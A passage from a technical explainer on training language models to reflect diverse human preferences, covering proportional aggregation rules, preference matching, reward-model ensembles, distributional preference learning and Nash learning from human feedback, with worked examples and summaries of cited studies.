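The first two policies match the first-choice shares exactly. The shares must add up to 1 and none can exceed its cap, so when the caps add up to 1, every share must equal its cap. In the other two rows, the caps allow several sets of shares. For example, if half the labellers rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair is tied and each response gets 33%, although the first-choice shares are 50% for A, 0% for B and 50% for C.

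No share exceeds its cap, so each response's probability is at least its share divided by the sum of the caps. With two-thirds majorities, the caps sum to 1.33, so each response's probability is at least 75% of its share. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons without knowing the true shares.

The guarantee never falls below 2/M. The worst result of a is at most P(a over b), and the worst result of b is at most P(b over a). Those two probabilities add up to 1, so any two worst results add up to at most 1, and all M add up to at most M/2. The rule therefore always achieves the highest guarantee that any method could offer for every population.

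With three responses, no other method could guarantee more from the same comparisons, because every set of shares that respects the caps is possible. With four or more, some of those sets would require labellers with inconsistent rankings. A more elaborate calculation could rule them out and might improve the guarantee. Kim and colleagues use the caps because they are much easier to compute.

The rule is monotonic, because moving a response up in someone's ranking can't lower its own cap or raise another response's. It is also Pareto efficient, because if everyone prefers a to b, then b's worst result is zero and so is its probability.

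A group can still gain by lying, within limits. Suppose half the labellers rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, so each response gets a probability of one third. If the first half claim to rank them A, C, B, everyone appears to prefer C to B. B's cap then falls to zero, and A's probability rises from one third to one half, the share of labellers who truly rank it first.

The best such a group can do is to report its favourite honestly and rearrange the rest of its ranking to lower the caps of other responses. Those caps can't fall below the shares of the people who truly favour them. If a group makes up a share w of the population and its favourite has a cap of u, lying can raise the favourite's probability to at most

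u / (u + 1 − w).

For the 40 labellers who favour A, this gives 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60), or 40%, which they already get by answering honestly. A group gains from lying only when its favourite's cap is higher than the group's true share or when lying can lower the other caps.

### Leaning towards the majority

Some developers may want a policy that reflects minority views but gives the majority's choice more than its share. A version of the rule with an adjustable setting, β, makes each response's probability proportional to

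u(a) × exp(β × u(a)).

When β is 0, this is the original rule. Increasing β moves probability towards the response with the largest cap, which eventually gets all of it.

| β | A | B | C | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 60% | 32% | 8% | 92% | 8% |
| 50 | 93% | 7% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

In the limit, the rule picks the response that does best in its worst pairwise comparison. Voting theorists call this the minimax method. It picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in every comparison, so its cap is above one half. Every other response loses to the Condorcet winner and therefore has a cap below one half. The hundred labellers have no Condorcet winner, and for them the rule picks A in the limit.

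The smaller the winner's margin, the larger β must be to give it most of the probability. With ten responses and a Condorcet winner that gets 60% of the vote in its closest pairwise comparison, β must be about 20 to guarantee it 90% of the probability. If it gets only 51% in that comparison, β must be about 220. At any fixed β, narrow winners therefore get less extra probability than clear ones, which avoids the sudden switch that a maximal lottery makes when a majority becomes a minority.

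### A test on film rankings

Kim and colleagues first tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a film-rating website. They compared it with RLHF and with NLHF, which here corresponds to a maximal lottery. In each of 50 trials, they drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons from the rankings and gave them to each method.

One measure was how often a person would prefer the policy's choice to a film drawn at random. Another was proportionality, calculated by dividing each film's probability by the share of people who ranked it first and taking the lowest result. A proportionality of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 means the policy never picks some people's favourite film.

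| Method | Win rate against a random film | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule, β = 0 | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| NLHF | 0.771 | 0 |
| RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |

Every film got at least about half of its share under the proportional rule, but the win rate was 18 percentage points lower. As β increased, the win rate rose to 0.778 and proportionality fell to zero.

Each measure favours one method by design. Without a KL penalty, RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda score, which is the one most likely to beat a random alternative, so no policy can achieve a higher win rate. Any policy that always gives one response scores zero for proportionality unless everyone has the same favourite. The test is therefore more informative about the size of the trade-off, and how much the rule can recover from comparisons alone, than about which method scores better on each measure.

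The caps averaged 0.189 per film, almost four times the average true first-choice share, which must be 0.05 with 20 films. The caps therefore guaranteed only about 26% of each share, though the policy did considerably better than that.

The rule also gave people less reason to lie. When one group misreported its preferences, its favourite film gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 points under NLHF. Under the rule with β set to 1, the gain was less than 0.1 points. The rule remained harder to manipulate than both baselines for values of β up to 10.

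### Tests on a language model

The exact rule needs a preference probability for every pair of responses, which nobody can collect for open-ended text. To approximate it, Kim and colleagues first train a model to predict each response's toughest rival, the one that labellers most often prefer to it. For every comparison in the data, the training loss makes the model less likely to predict that the losing response is the winner's toughest rival. They then estimate each cap from the predictions and the observed preferences.

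They then train the policy to match the probabilities that the rule assigns to those estimates. In both steps, KL penalties keep the model being trained close to the reference model. One model can do both jobs if the input format indicates which is required. The method needs about as much compute as RLHF and more than DPO.

They tested this method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and compared it with DPO. One test used ten questions about favourite colours, with ten colours as the possible answers. They simulated 1,000 labellers and drew 10,000 comparisons. Each labeller's score for a colour was a common score plus individual variation.

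The other two tests used 52,000 prompts from the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset. For the expertise test, GPT-4.1 wrote one answer suitable for a primary school pupil and one that only a doctoral student in the field could follow. For the style test, it wrote one friendly and one unfriendly answer. In the simulated population, 80% preferred one kind of answer and 20% preferred the other, and each prompt had one comparison. GPT-4.1 then classified the trained model's answers.

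| Test | Measure | β = 0 | β = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Win rate | 0.616 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Colours | Proportionality | 0.088 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | Win rate | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.770 |
| Expertise | Proportionality | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| Style | Win rate | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.848 |
| Style | Proportionality | 0.501 | 0.364 | 0.379 |

The win rate here is against the model before training. In the colour test, raising β increased the win rate and reduced proportionality, as expected. The style test showed a weaker trade-off. In the expertise test, β made almost no difference, and DPO scored about the same as the proportional rule. Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker pattern on Alpaca-GPT4 largely to errors in GPT-4.1's classifications.

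Classification errors may explain part of the result, but the scores are far below what the exact rule would achieve. With only two responses, the caps equal the shares, so the exact rule would score 1 in the expertise and style tests when β is 0. The trained models scored 0.14 in the expertise test and 0.50 in the style test. If the smaller group was the one underrepresented in the expertise test, its kind of answer appeared about 3% of the time instead of 20%.

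The colour test used no classifier because the answers were short enough to read their probabilities directly from the model. With ten responses, the exact rule guarantees every colour at least 20% of its share, but the trained model gave one colour less than 9%. Training must therefore have lost much of the guaranteed proportionality, perhaps because of the KL penalty, estimation errors or the limits of a small model. The experiments support the claim that β can steer a language model on a simple task, but they don't show that the method can match a population's views in ordinary text.

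### Compromises and near-ties

Proportionality counts only first choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks second has a target probability of zero. If half of a population ranks A, B, C and the other half ranks C, B, A, the rule gives B a probability of one third, but only because the pairwise comparisons would also be consistent with half the labellers ranking B first. Kim and colleagues leave the use of lower rankings to future work.

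The same uncertainty can put responses in the wrong order. In another of their examples, 30% of labellers rank A, B, C, 10% rank B, C, A, 30% rank C, A, B, and 30% rank C, B, A. The first-choice shares are therefore 30% for A, 10% for B and 60% for C. Only 30% of labellers prefer A to C, so A's cap is 0.30. B's cap is 0.40, because 40% prefer it to A and 40% prefer it to C. The policy gives A 23%, B 31% and C 46%. B gets three times its first-choice share and a higher probability than A, although more labellers rank A first and most prefer A to B.

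Adding more candidates usually makes the approximation worse. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which 60% of users rank six AI models from *a* to *f* and the other 40% rank them from *f* to *a*. Every comparison splits 60 to 40, so the cap is 0.6 for *a* and 0.4 for each of the others. The proportional rule gives 23% to *a* and 15% to each of the others. Models *b* to *e*, which nobody ranks first, together get 62% of the probability.

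Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population with the same totals in which every user ranks f fourth, so no method could tell from these comparisons that f has such a large following. To choose a shortlist of k models that represents large groups of users, they ask each user for more comparisons, roughly in proportion to k. They prove that for any model left off the shortlist, the share of users who prefer it to everything on the list is at most about 16/k. That guarantee is meaningful only for lists of more than 16 models, though the method did better in their experiments.

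The dilution is less severe when some responses are clearly better than others. Kim and colleagues simulated 1,000 labellers whose rankings combined a common order with individual variation. With 20 responses, the caps guaranteed an average of 34% of each share, compared with the 10% that the rule guarantees in the worst case. Answers sampled from a language model may be harder to separate, particularly if many are good.

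The proportional rule also gives a view more probability when it appears in several wordings. Suppose the hundred labellers' candidates again include a second, equally popular wording of B. Both wordings have a cap of 0.35, so B's total probability rises from 35% to 52%. With ten equally popular wordings, it would be 84%. Random dictatorship would keep the total at 35%. A developer who uses the proportional rule therefore has to group similar answers first.

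Small samples can also distort the caps. Each cap is the lowest of several estimated probabilities, so noise in the estimates tends to make it too low. A cap below the true share no longer supports the guarantee. This matters more when there are many candidates and few labellers for each pair, as is common in preference data.

Even with perfect training, it would be difficult to check whether a model's open-ended answers were proportional. Reading probabilities from the model works for a list of colours, but the same opinion can be worded in an enormous number of ways. Using another model to classify the answers introduces errors, and someone still has to choose the categories. Kim and colleagues suggest choosing β on a small synthetic dataset where proportionality is easy to measure. That value may not suit other data, since raising β from 0 to 1 eliminated proportionality in their colour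 test but barely changed it in their expertise test.

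## Can reward models be made to yield a distribution?

Developers can get a distribution over responses from a single reward model by changing the penalty used in training. They can also fit several reward models whose rankings differ as often as people's do, and draw one at random for each answer. The resulting distributions reflect labellers' views in different ways.

### Preference matching

If 51% of labellers prefer one of two responses, RLHF without a penalty always gives that response. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, propose a policy that they call preference matching:

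π(a) = exp(r(a)) / (sum of exp(r(b)) over all responses b).

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the policy gives the first response 51% of the time. With more than two, the policy gives each response with probability equal to the share of people who would rank it first if the population followed the Luce model, with exp(r(a)) as the weight of response a.

To train a model towards this policy, they look for a bonus R that depends only on a response's own probability. Training then maximises

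sum over a of π(a) × [r(a) + R(π(a))].

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. The following quantity must therefore be the same for every response:

r(a) + R(π(a)) + π(a) × R′(π(a)).

For the target policy, r(a) equals log π(a) plus a constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π × R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π × R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

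R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The two constants don't affect the result. The last term's average over the policy's responses is C₂ times the number of possible responses, whatever the policy is. Only −log π matters, and its average is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the probability is more evenly spread. Preference matching therefore maximises average reward plus entropy.

The entropy term must have a weight of exactly 1, because any smaller weight exaggerates majorities.

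The KL penalty with τ at 1 includes this entropy term. It also includes the average log-probability of the policy's responses under the reference model, which favours responses that model already tended to produce. Suppose the only candidates were the two responses to which Qwen2.5-7B initially assigned probabilities of 95.6% and 4.4%, and 60% of labellers preferred the less likely one. With τ at 1, RLHF would produce that response about 6% of the time, while preference matching would produce it 60% of the time.

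Xiao and colleagues prove that a broad family of other measures of distance from the reference model has the same problem. They also sampled pairs of responses from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually made one response in a pair far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because the probability of a longer response is a product of more token probabilities.

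### What the matched policy represents

For the hundred labellers, the Bradley–Terry fit leads to a different policy from both random dictatorship and the maximal lottery:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference matching | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| First-choice shares | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 20% | 30% |

The first row would equal the first-choice shares if these people followed the Luce model, but they don't, because that model doesn't allow a Condorcet cycle. The policy isn't a maximal lottery either, since always answering A would beat it by about 6 percentage points. Its probabilities describe an imaginary population that follows the Luce model and gives each response the same Borda score as the real one.

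Preference matching can still give responses the wrong shares when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. If every pair is tied, preference matching gives all the responses equal probability, regardless of how many people have each one as their favourite.

The policy also depends on how many wordings of each answer are among the candidates. In the example with a hundred labellers, adding a second, equally popular wording of B and refitting the rewards raises B's total probability from 38% to 54%.

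Xiao and colleagues intend the method only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion. If 10% of labellers preferred a wrong answer to a factual question, a policy that perfectly matched the distribution of labellers' preferences would give that answer 10% of the time.

### Preference matching on real text

The basic method worked poorly on real text. The formula gives some probability to every text the model could produce, and most of those are nonsense. Suppose every nonsensical text scored 10 points below a good answer, making each one about 22,000 times less likely. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion possible two-token texts, and the nonsensical ones together would be far more likely than the good answer.

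Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probabilities to the tokens it produces. Lower perplexity usually means more natural text. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity was about 2,344 after preference matching and 7 after RLHF. For Llama-2-7B, it was 7.15 after preference matching and 5.48 after RLHF.

Their solution applies the entropy term only to responses that the reference model gives with probability at least α, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. They prove that the resulting policy matches the rewards among responses above the threshold. But if α is 0.3, at most three responses to any prompt can reach it, and a response of several sentences almost never would. More text would meet the threshold if it applied to individual tokens, but the theorem is about whole responses.

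They trained both language models on comparisons from HH-RLHF. For each test prompt, they sampled two responses and compared the trained model's relative probabilities for them with the probabilities implied by the reward model. The mismatch is a KL divergence, so zero would be a perfect match. These are the results for Llama-2-7B with τ at 1, the value the theory requires:

| Method | Mismatch | Length in tokens | Perplexity | Entropy |
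|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Matching, α = 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
| Matching, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| Matching, α = 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |

Preference matching reduced the mismatch by 7 to 41% across all the settings tested on the two models. But it also produced longer responses and lower entropy in every setting, even though it is supposed to increase entropy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the policy on responses that were already likely. The test compares each language model with its reward model, so it doesn't measure how well either matches people's preferences.

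### Preference matching in games

A maximal lottery is the equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are margins. It doesn't achieve preference matching when the Bradley–Terry model holds, because the response with the highest reward is then a Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based on preference probabilities can make preference matching the equilibrium in general.

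The theorem covers any target policy π that gives every response some probability. It makes four assumptions:

- A response's payoff against itself is a constant, C.
- The payoff for a against a different response b is f(π(a) / π(b)), where f is a smooth function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this includes every smooth function of P(a over b).
- C and f don't change with the target policy or the number of responses, n.
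- The target must be the only equilibrium. Otherwise, a game in which every payoff is the same would qualify, because every policy would be an equilibrium.

If the target is the only equilibrium, it must earn the same average payoff against every response. This has to remain true when a little probability moves from one response in the target to another. Comparing the average payoffs before and after the move shows that f(x) + x × f′(x) must be constant, so f(x) = c/x + d for some constants c and d. The target's average payoff against response b is then

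d + (C + (n − 1) × c − d) × π(b).

For this to be the same against every response, d must equal C + (n − 1) × c, which makes the payoff depend on n unless c is zero. If c is zero, every payoff equals C and the equilibrium isn't unique. Either way, one of the assumptions fails.

A payoff that depends on n can work. For example, each response could earn n − 1 against itself, and response a could earn −π(b) / π(a) against a different response b. But for a language model, n is the number of possible texts, which is enormous and usually unknown.

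The theorem doesn't cover games that include an entropy bonus, which Shi and colleagues leave to future work. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, such a game can produce preference matching. With log-odds as the payoff, the payoff for response a against response b is r(a) − r(b). The opponent's choice then has no effect on which policy is best, so each player maximises reward plus entropy. When the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold, as with the hundred labellers, there is no agreed definition of the policy the game should match.

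### Ensembles of reward models

Several reward models together can reproduce a Condorcet cycle, which a single one can't. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble, which is a set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. The ensemble's predicted share for a over b is the total weight of the reward functions that score a above b. An ensemble is perfectly pairwise calibrated if this prediction equals P(a over b) for every pair. Its calibration error, ε, is the average squared difference between the two.

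For the hundred labellers, a perfectly calibrated ensemble has three reward functions, one for each ranking, each weighted by the share of labellers with that ranking. Sampling a reward function by weight and returning its top response gives A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%, the same as random dictatorship.

In general, this process gives random dictatorship for an imagined population that matches the real one on every pairwise comparison but may have different favourite responses. Halpern and colleagues accept any calibrated ensemble because anonymous comparisons can't identify the real population.

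The sampled answers don't reproduce the pairwise shares either. In the example, A makes up 53% of the answers that are either A or B, although 65% of labellers prefer A to B. The difference comes from the 25 labellers who rank C first. They prefer A to B, but the answer from their reward function is always C.

Giving each labeller a separate reward function would achieve perfect calibration, but developers don't know those functions. For one prompt with m candidate responses, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 reward functions are enough to achieve this, or 191 for 20 responses. However, Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find them in polynomial time unless P = NP, even when given every exact preference probability.

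Approximate calibration requires far fewer reward functions. If k labellers are drawn at random and their reward functions are weighted equally, the prediction for each pair is like a poll of k people. Its expected squared error is P(1 − P)/k, where P is the true share. This is never more than 1/(4k), so some ensemble of k reward functions has an average squared error of at most 1/(4k). For example, some ensemble of 25 reward functions has a typical error of at most 10 percentage points, regardless of the number of prompts or responses. The proof shows that a good ensemble exists, but not how to find one without knowing the labellers' reward functions.

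A calibrated ensemble could still include outliers, meaning reward functions that disagree with labellers much more often than necessary. Halpern and colleagues prove a limit on the total weight of outliers and on how much removing them can harm calibration. The limit is loose when labellers often disagree with each other. In HelpSteer2, an average of 26% of labellers oppose the majority on each pair, so even the best reward function disagrees with a random labeller at least that often. The theorem then can't guarantee that outliers have less than about a third of the weight.

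Training the ensemble requires the share of labellers who preferred each response, not just the majority's choice. The first reward model is trained on those shares, and each later one on the difference between the actual shares and the ensemble's current predictions.

Suppose 65% of labellers prefer response a to response b. The first model scores a higher, so the ensemble, which contains only that model, predicts that 100% prefer a. This is 35 points too high, so training pushes the second model to score b higher than a. Giving the two models weights of 0.65 and 0.35 would then make the ensemble match the labellers. After adding each model, the developer adjusts all the weights to reduce the remaining error.

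Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight reward models, each based on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets. They compared each ensemble with the lowest error possible for a single reward function that predicts either 0% or 100% for every pair. Ensembles of two to four models beat this benchmark on every dataset, and the improvement levelled off at around six models.

The benchmark is easy to beat when people are closely divided. Two opposite reward functions with equal weights contain no information about anyone's preferences and always predict a 50 to 50 split. If 65% of labellers prefer a, this prediction is off by 15 percentage points, while always siding with the majority is off by 35. Over a whole dataset, the pair has the lower squared error whenever the average majority is below 75%.

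| Dataset | Average majority | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 63% | people |
| HelpSteer2 | 74% | people |
| PersonalLLM | 76% | scores from AI models |
| Reddit TL;DR | 84% | people |

Beating the benchmark is therefore most impressive on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summary comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model would be harder to beat on all four datasets, because it can also predict percentages between 0 and 100.

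**From rewards to responses.** A developer can train one policy for each reward function, then sample one of them by weight to answer each prompt. Halpern and colleagues also suggest showing users several policies' answers, combining the answers into one, or choosing the policy that best fits a user's stated preferences.

For sampling to work as intended, each policy should nearly always give the response that its own reward function scores highest. This requires a small τ, because a strong KL penalty would pull the policy toward the reference model's distribution. Since the variety comes from drawing among policies, the usual objection to a small τ, that it makes a policy collapse to one response, doesn't apply here.

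Halpern and colleagues tested how much the reward models differed without training the separate policies. Each reward model ranked 100 sampled responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed within every ensemble and varied least on Reddit TL;DR. This is evidence that the reward models capture different preferences, but the experiment didn't measure how closely a mixture of trained policies would reflect a population's views.

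### A spread of scores for each response

Distributional preference learning, developed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, replaces each response's single score with a range of possible scores. The range reflects hidden context, meaning anything that affects labellers' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller is or which instructions they followed. The range therefore needn't narrow as more data arrive.

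One version gives each response a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, and assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution. The chance of preferring a to b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If a's mean is 1 point higher, the chance is 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 64% when both are 2. A second, categorical version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores, which allows other shapes. For example, a response could have a high chance of a very good score and a high chance of a very bad one.

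The spread helps to reveal disagreement that an ordinary reward model hides. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued each option below 0.8 at its own number. Half of the population valued each option from 0.8 upwards at twice its number, and the other half valued it at nothing. An ordinary reward model followed the Borda scores, which ranked option 0.7 above option 0.9 even though option 0.9 had the higher average value. Their method correctly gave the divisive options much wider spreads.

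They also propose a measure for a whole dataset, called r². It is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between responses, with the rest coming from the spread within each response. A low r² suggests that hidden context has a large effect. They calculated it for reward models trained on the two halves of HH-RLHF and on the combined data:

| Training data | r², normal version | r², categorical version |
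|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected that the combined data mixed two standards, even though the comparisons weren't labeled by standard. They give quite different r² values for the same data, so r² is more useful for comparing datasets than as an absolute measure of disagreement.

The spread of scores can also make a reward model more cautious, but in the jailbreak tests all of the protection came from judging responses by the bottom 1% of their scores. Without that step, the normal and categorical versions preferred the harmful answer for 30.5% and 32.1% of jailbreaks, more often than an ordinary reward model did. The step lowered the normal version's rate to 20.3% and improved the categorical version's rate by more.

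A spread of scores still doesn't determine how often a model should give each response. The model could draw a score for each response and give the one with the highest score, but the resulting distribution wouldn't match the share of people who rank each response first. Suppose half of a population loves A and dislikes C, the other half loves C and dislikes A, and everyone finds B fairly good. If the draws were independent, A and C would both get their low score a quarter of the time, and the model would then give B, although nobody ranks B first. This happens because the separate spreads don't show that the people who love A are the same people who dislike C.

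Later work has tried to serve the groups whose differing preferences cause the spread. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats conflicting group preferences as separate objectives and looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) instead infers a hidden variable that represents each user's preferences, so the reward model can score the same response differently for different people. Answers can then vary between users without being random for any one user.

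## How is a language model trained towards a maximal lottery?

A linear program can find a maximal lottery when there are few enough candidates to list, but a language model has far too many possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible responses of 20 tokens. Training therefore uses samples. The model writes two responses, a second model estimates which one labellers would prefer, and a small update makes the preferred response more likely. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), usually shortened to NLHF, describes the method that most later ones are based on.

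### A model that compares two responses

NLHF uses the same comparisons as RLHF. Developers need to randomise which response comes first, both on the labeller's screen and in the model's input. Otherwise a habit of picking the first response looks like a real preference.

The preference model reads the prompt and both responses, and returns an estimate of P(a over b). Munos and colleagues built theirs from a language model, which they instructed to act as an expert rater of summaries and to answer 1 or 2. They converted one of its output numbers into a probability and trained the model to minimise

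loss = −log P(chosen over rejected).

A reward model is trained with the same loss, but it must compute P from the difference between two scores. A preference model doesn't have this restriction, so it can reproduce the cycle in the hundred labellers' preferences.

When Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the game without a penalty leads to a maximal lottery, they count a labeller with no preference between two responses as half a win for each, as if the labeller had tossed a coin. If 30% of people prefer a, 20% prefer b and 50% have no preference, P(a over b) is 0.30 + 0.25, or 0.55. Discarding the people with no preference would raise P(a over b) to 0.60 and double a's margin over b, which could change the lottery if a and b were part of a cycle.

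Munos and colleagues trained a preference model and a reward model of the same size, about 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 comparisons of summaries. The preference model matched held-out human choices 78% of the time, compared with 76% for the reward model.

They expect a larger advantage when training runs for several rounds. A reward model's scores depend on which responses labellers happened to compare, so developers have to refit it as the policy changes. A preference model estimates each pair separately, so with enough data its estimates don't depend on where the pairs came from, and developers can keep the model and add to it. With limited data, the estimates will be worst for the kinds of response the model has rarely seen.

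### The game with a KL penalty

Two policies, π and π′, each write a response to the same prompt. The payoff is the probability that a labeller prefers the response from π, minus a penalty for π and plus a penalty for π′:

P(π over π′) − τ × KL(π, reference) + τ × KL(π′, reference).

The first player tries to raise this number and the second tries to lower it, so each is penalized for its own distance from the reference model. The penalty keeps both policies close to text on which the preference model is reliable. It also gives the game exactly one equilibrium, even where ties would allow several maximal lotteries.

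Both players use the same policy at the equilibrium. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, writes it as

π(a) proportional to reference(a) × exp(w(a) / τ),

where w(a) is the win rate of response a against π itself, counting a comparison between identical responses as half a win. RLHF has the same formula with a fixed reward in place of w(a). Here the win rates depend on the policy, so the policy appears on both sides. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium, an idea from economics in which players choose better options more often without always choosing the best.

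For the hundred labellers, with a reference model that finds A, B and C equally likely, the equilibrium is:

| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 21% | 28% |
| no penalty | 50% | 20% | 30% |

These values of τ aren't comparable with the ones used for RLHF, because a win rate can't exceed 1, while a reward can be any size. Holliday and colleagues show that τ must also be doubled to give the same equilibrium when the game's payoffs are written as margins rather than probabilities.

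If a Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly and the policy can be any distribution over responses, maximising reward and solving the game without a penalty lead to the same policy. Munos and colleagues show that the results can differ if the policy is restricted, as any real network is. In their example, three responses have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must give the first response exactly twice the probability of the second. Mixing the first two gives the highest average reward, 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third. But labellers would prefer the third response to that mixture 50.5% of the time.

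### Why one round of training is not enough

The simplest way to look for the equilibrium is self-play, in which the model competes against itself. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that two players in a symmetric game who start from the same policy will make the same updates, so one is enough. Their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), samples several responses from the current model and uses each one's win rate against the others as its reward. With a short list of responses and no penalty, the update is

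new π(a) proportional to π(a) × exp(η × w(a)),

where η is the step size.

Starting from a policy that gives A, B and C equal probability, the win rates are:

- A: (0.50 + 0.65 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.517
- B: (0.35 + 0.50 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.533
- C: (0.60 + 0.25 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.450

B gains the most. These are the Borda scores with one extra comparison, the tie with an identical response, so the first update favours the Borda winner, as RLHF does. But as B becomes more common, beating it counts for more, and A beats B. The table shows how the policy changes over the updates with η set to 5, a large step that makes the pattern easy to see.

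| Updates | A | B | C | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | B |
| 1 | 36% | 39% | 26% | A |
| 2 | 41% | 40% | 19% | A |
| 7 | 78% | 9% | 13% | C |
| 15 | 19% | 11% | 70% | B |
| 20 | 20% | 75% | 5% | A |

The policy chases the cycle. A becomes common, then C, which beats A, then B, which beats C. It never settles, and in this example every update takes it further from the maximal lottery. The KL divergence from the lottery to the policy changes at each step by

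log(average of exp(η × w)) − η/2,

where the average is over the policy's own responses. A policy always wins half of its comparisons against itself, so the average of η × w is η/2. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the change can't be negative. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it.

The average of the policies performs much better. The first 20 policies in this run, counting the starting one, average about 45% A, 23% B and 33% C. No response beats that mixture by more than 3 percentage points, whereas the policy after 20 updates loses to A by 21. Swamy and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, the average approaches a maximal lottery as the number of updates grows.

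They also produced the cycle in a simulated robot. They defined preferences so that each position on a plane lost to the positions an eighth of a turn ahead of it. During training, the robot's final position moved in full circles, and together these positions covered all directions, as the symmetry of the preferences requires. They ran their experiments on tasks of this kind and left language models to later work.

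Their guarantee is loose for text. The margin by which any opponent can beat the average policy is at most

8H × √(log(number of options per step) / T)

after T updates, where H is the number of steps. For a response of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, this falls below 1, the largest possible margin, only after about 7 million updates. The bound is much better when one response clearly beats all the others.

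In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove a general version of the pattern in the first two rows of the table, for preferences close to what a single reward could explain. The first step of a natural NLHF algorithm then matches RLHF, with each response's average preference over the reference model's responses as its reward. The cyclic part of people's preferences has no effect until the second step, which produces most of its effect. Two steps may therefore be enough when cycles are weak. A method that trains once against a fixed opponent, such as identity preference optimisation (IPO), takes only the first step.

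### Nash-MD

An average policy is awkward for a language model because developers would have to store every version and pick one at random for each answer. Averaging the versions' parameters would leave only one model to store, but its policy would differ from the average policy. A training method whose final policy is itself close to the equilibrium is much more convenient. This property is called last-iterate convergence.

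Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD to have it. (MD stands for mirror descent, a family of algorithms that includes the self-play update.) Each update begins by mixing the current policy with the reference model:

m(a) proportional to π(a)^(1 − ητ) × reference(a)^(ητ).

It then treats the mixture as both the opponent and the starting point:

new π(a) proportional to m(a) × exp(η × win rate of a against m).

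The pull towards the reference model damps the circling. Ordinary mirror descent on the penalised game has the same pull, but it measures win rates against the current policy rather than the mixture. With that one change, and with step sizes that shrink over time, Munos and colleagues prove that after T updates

KL(equilibrium, policy) ≤ 8 / (τ² × (T + 1)).

With τ at 0.1 and the same hundred labellers, the first update gives 37% A, 44% B and 19% C, so B leads again. The second gives 41%, 40% and 19%, which puts A ahead. After four updates, A has reached its equilibrium value of 44%, while B has fallen to 36%, still above its equilibrium value of 32%. But the theorem guarantees a divergence below 0.01 only after about 80,000 updates, or 100 times as many if τ is 0.01.

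For a language model, Munos and colleagues turn this into a loop:

1. Pick a prompt.
2. Sample one response, y, from the current policy and another, y′, from the mixture.
3. Ask the preference model for P(y over y′).
4. Make y more likely if P(y over y′) − ½ − τ × log(π(y) / reference(y)) is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Sampling from the exact mixture would require adding up the probabilities of every possible text. The version that trains language models instead mixes the two models' predictions for each next token, which gives a slightly different distribution. It also takes a single small step at a time and lets developers set the mixing weight separately from τ. A weight of 0 is plain self-play, and a weight of 1 means always playing against the reference model. Weights between 0.125 and 0.375 worked best in the paper's summarisation tests. Because of these changes, the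 convergence theorem doesn't strictly cover this version.
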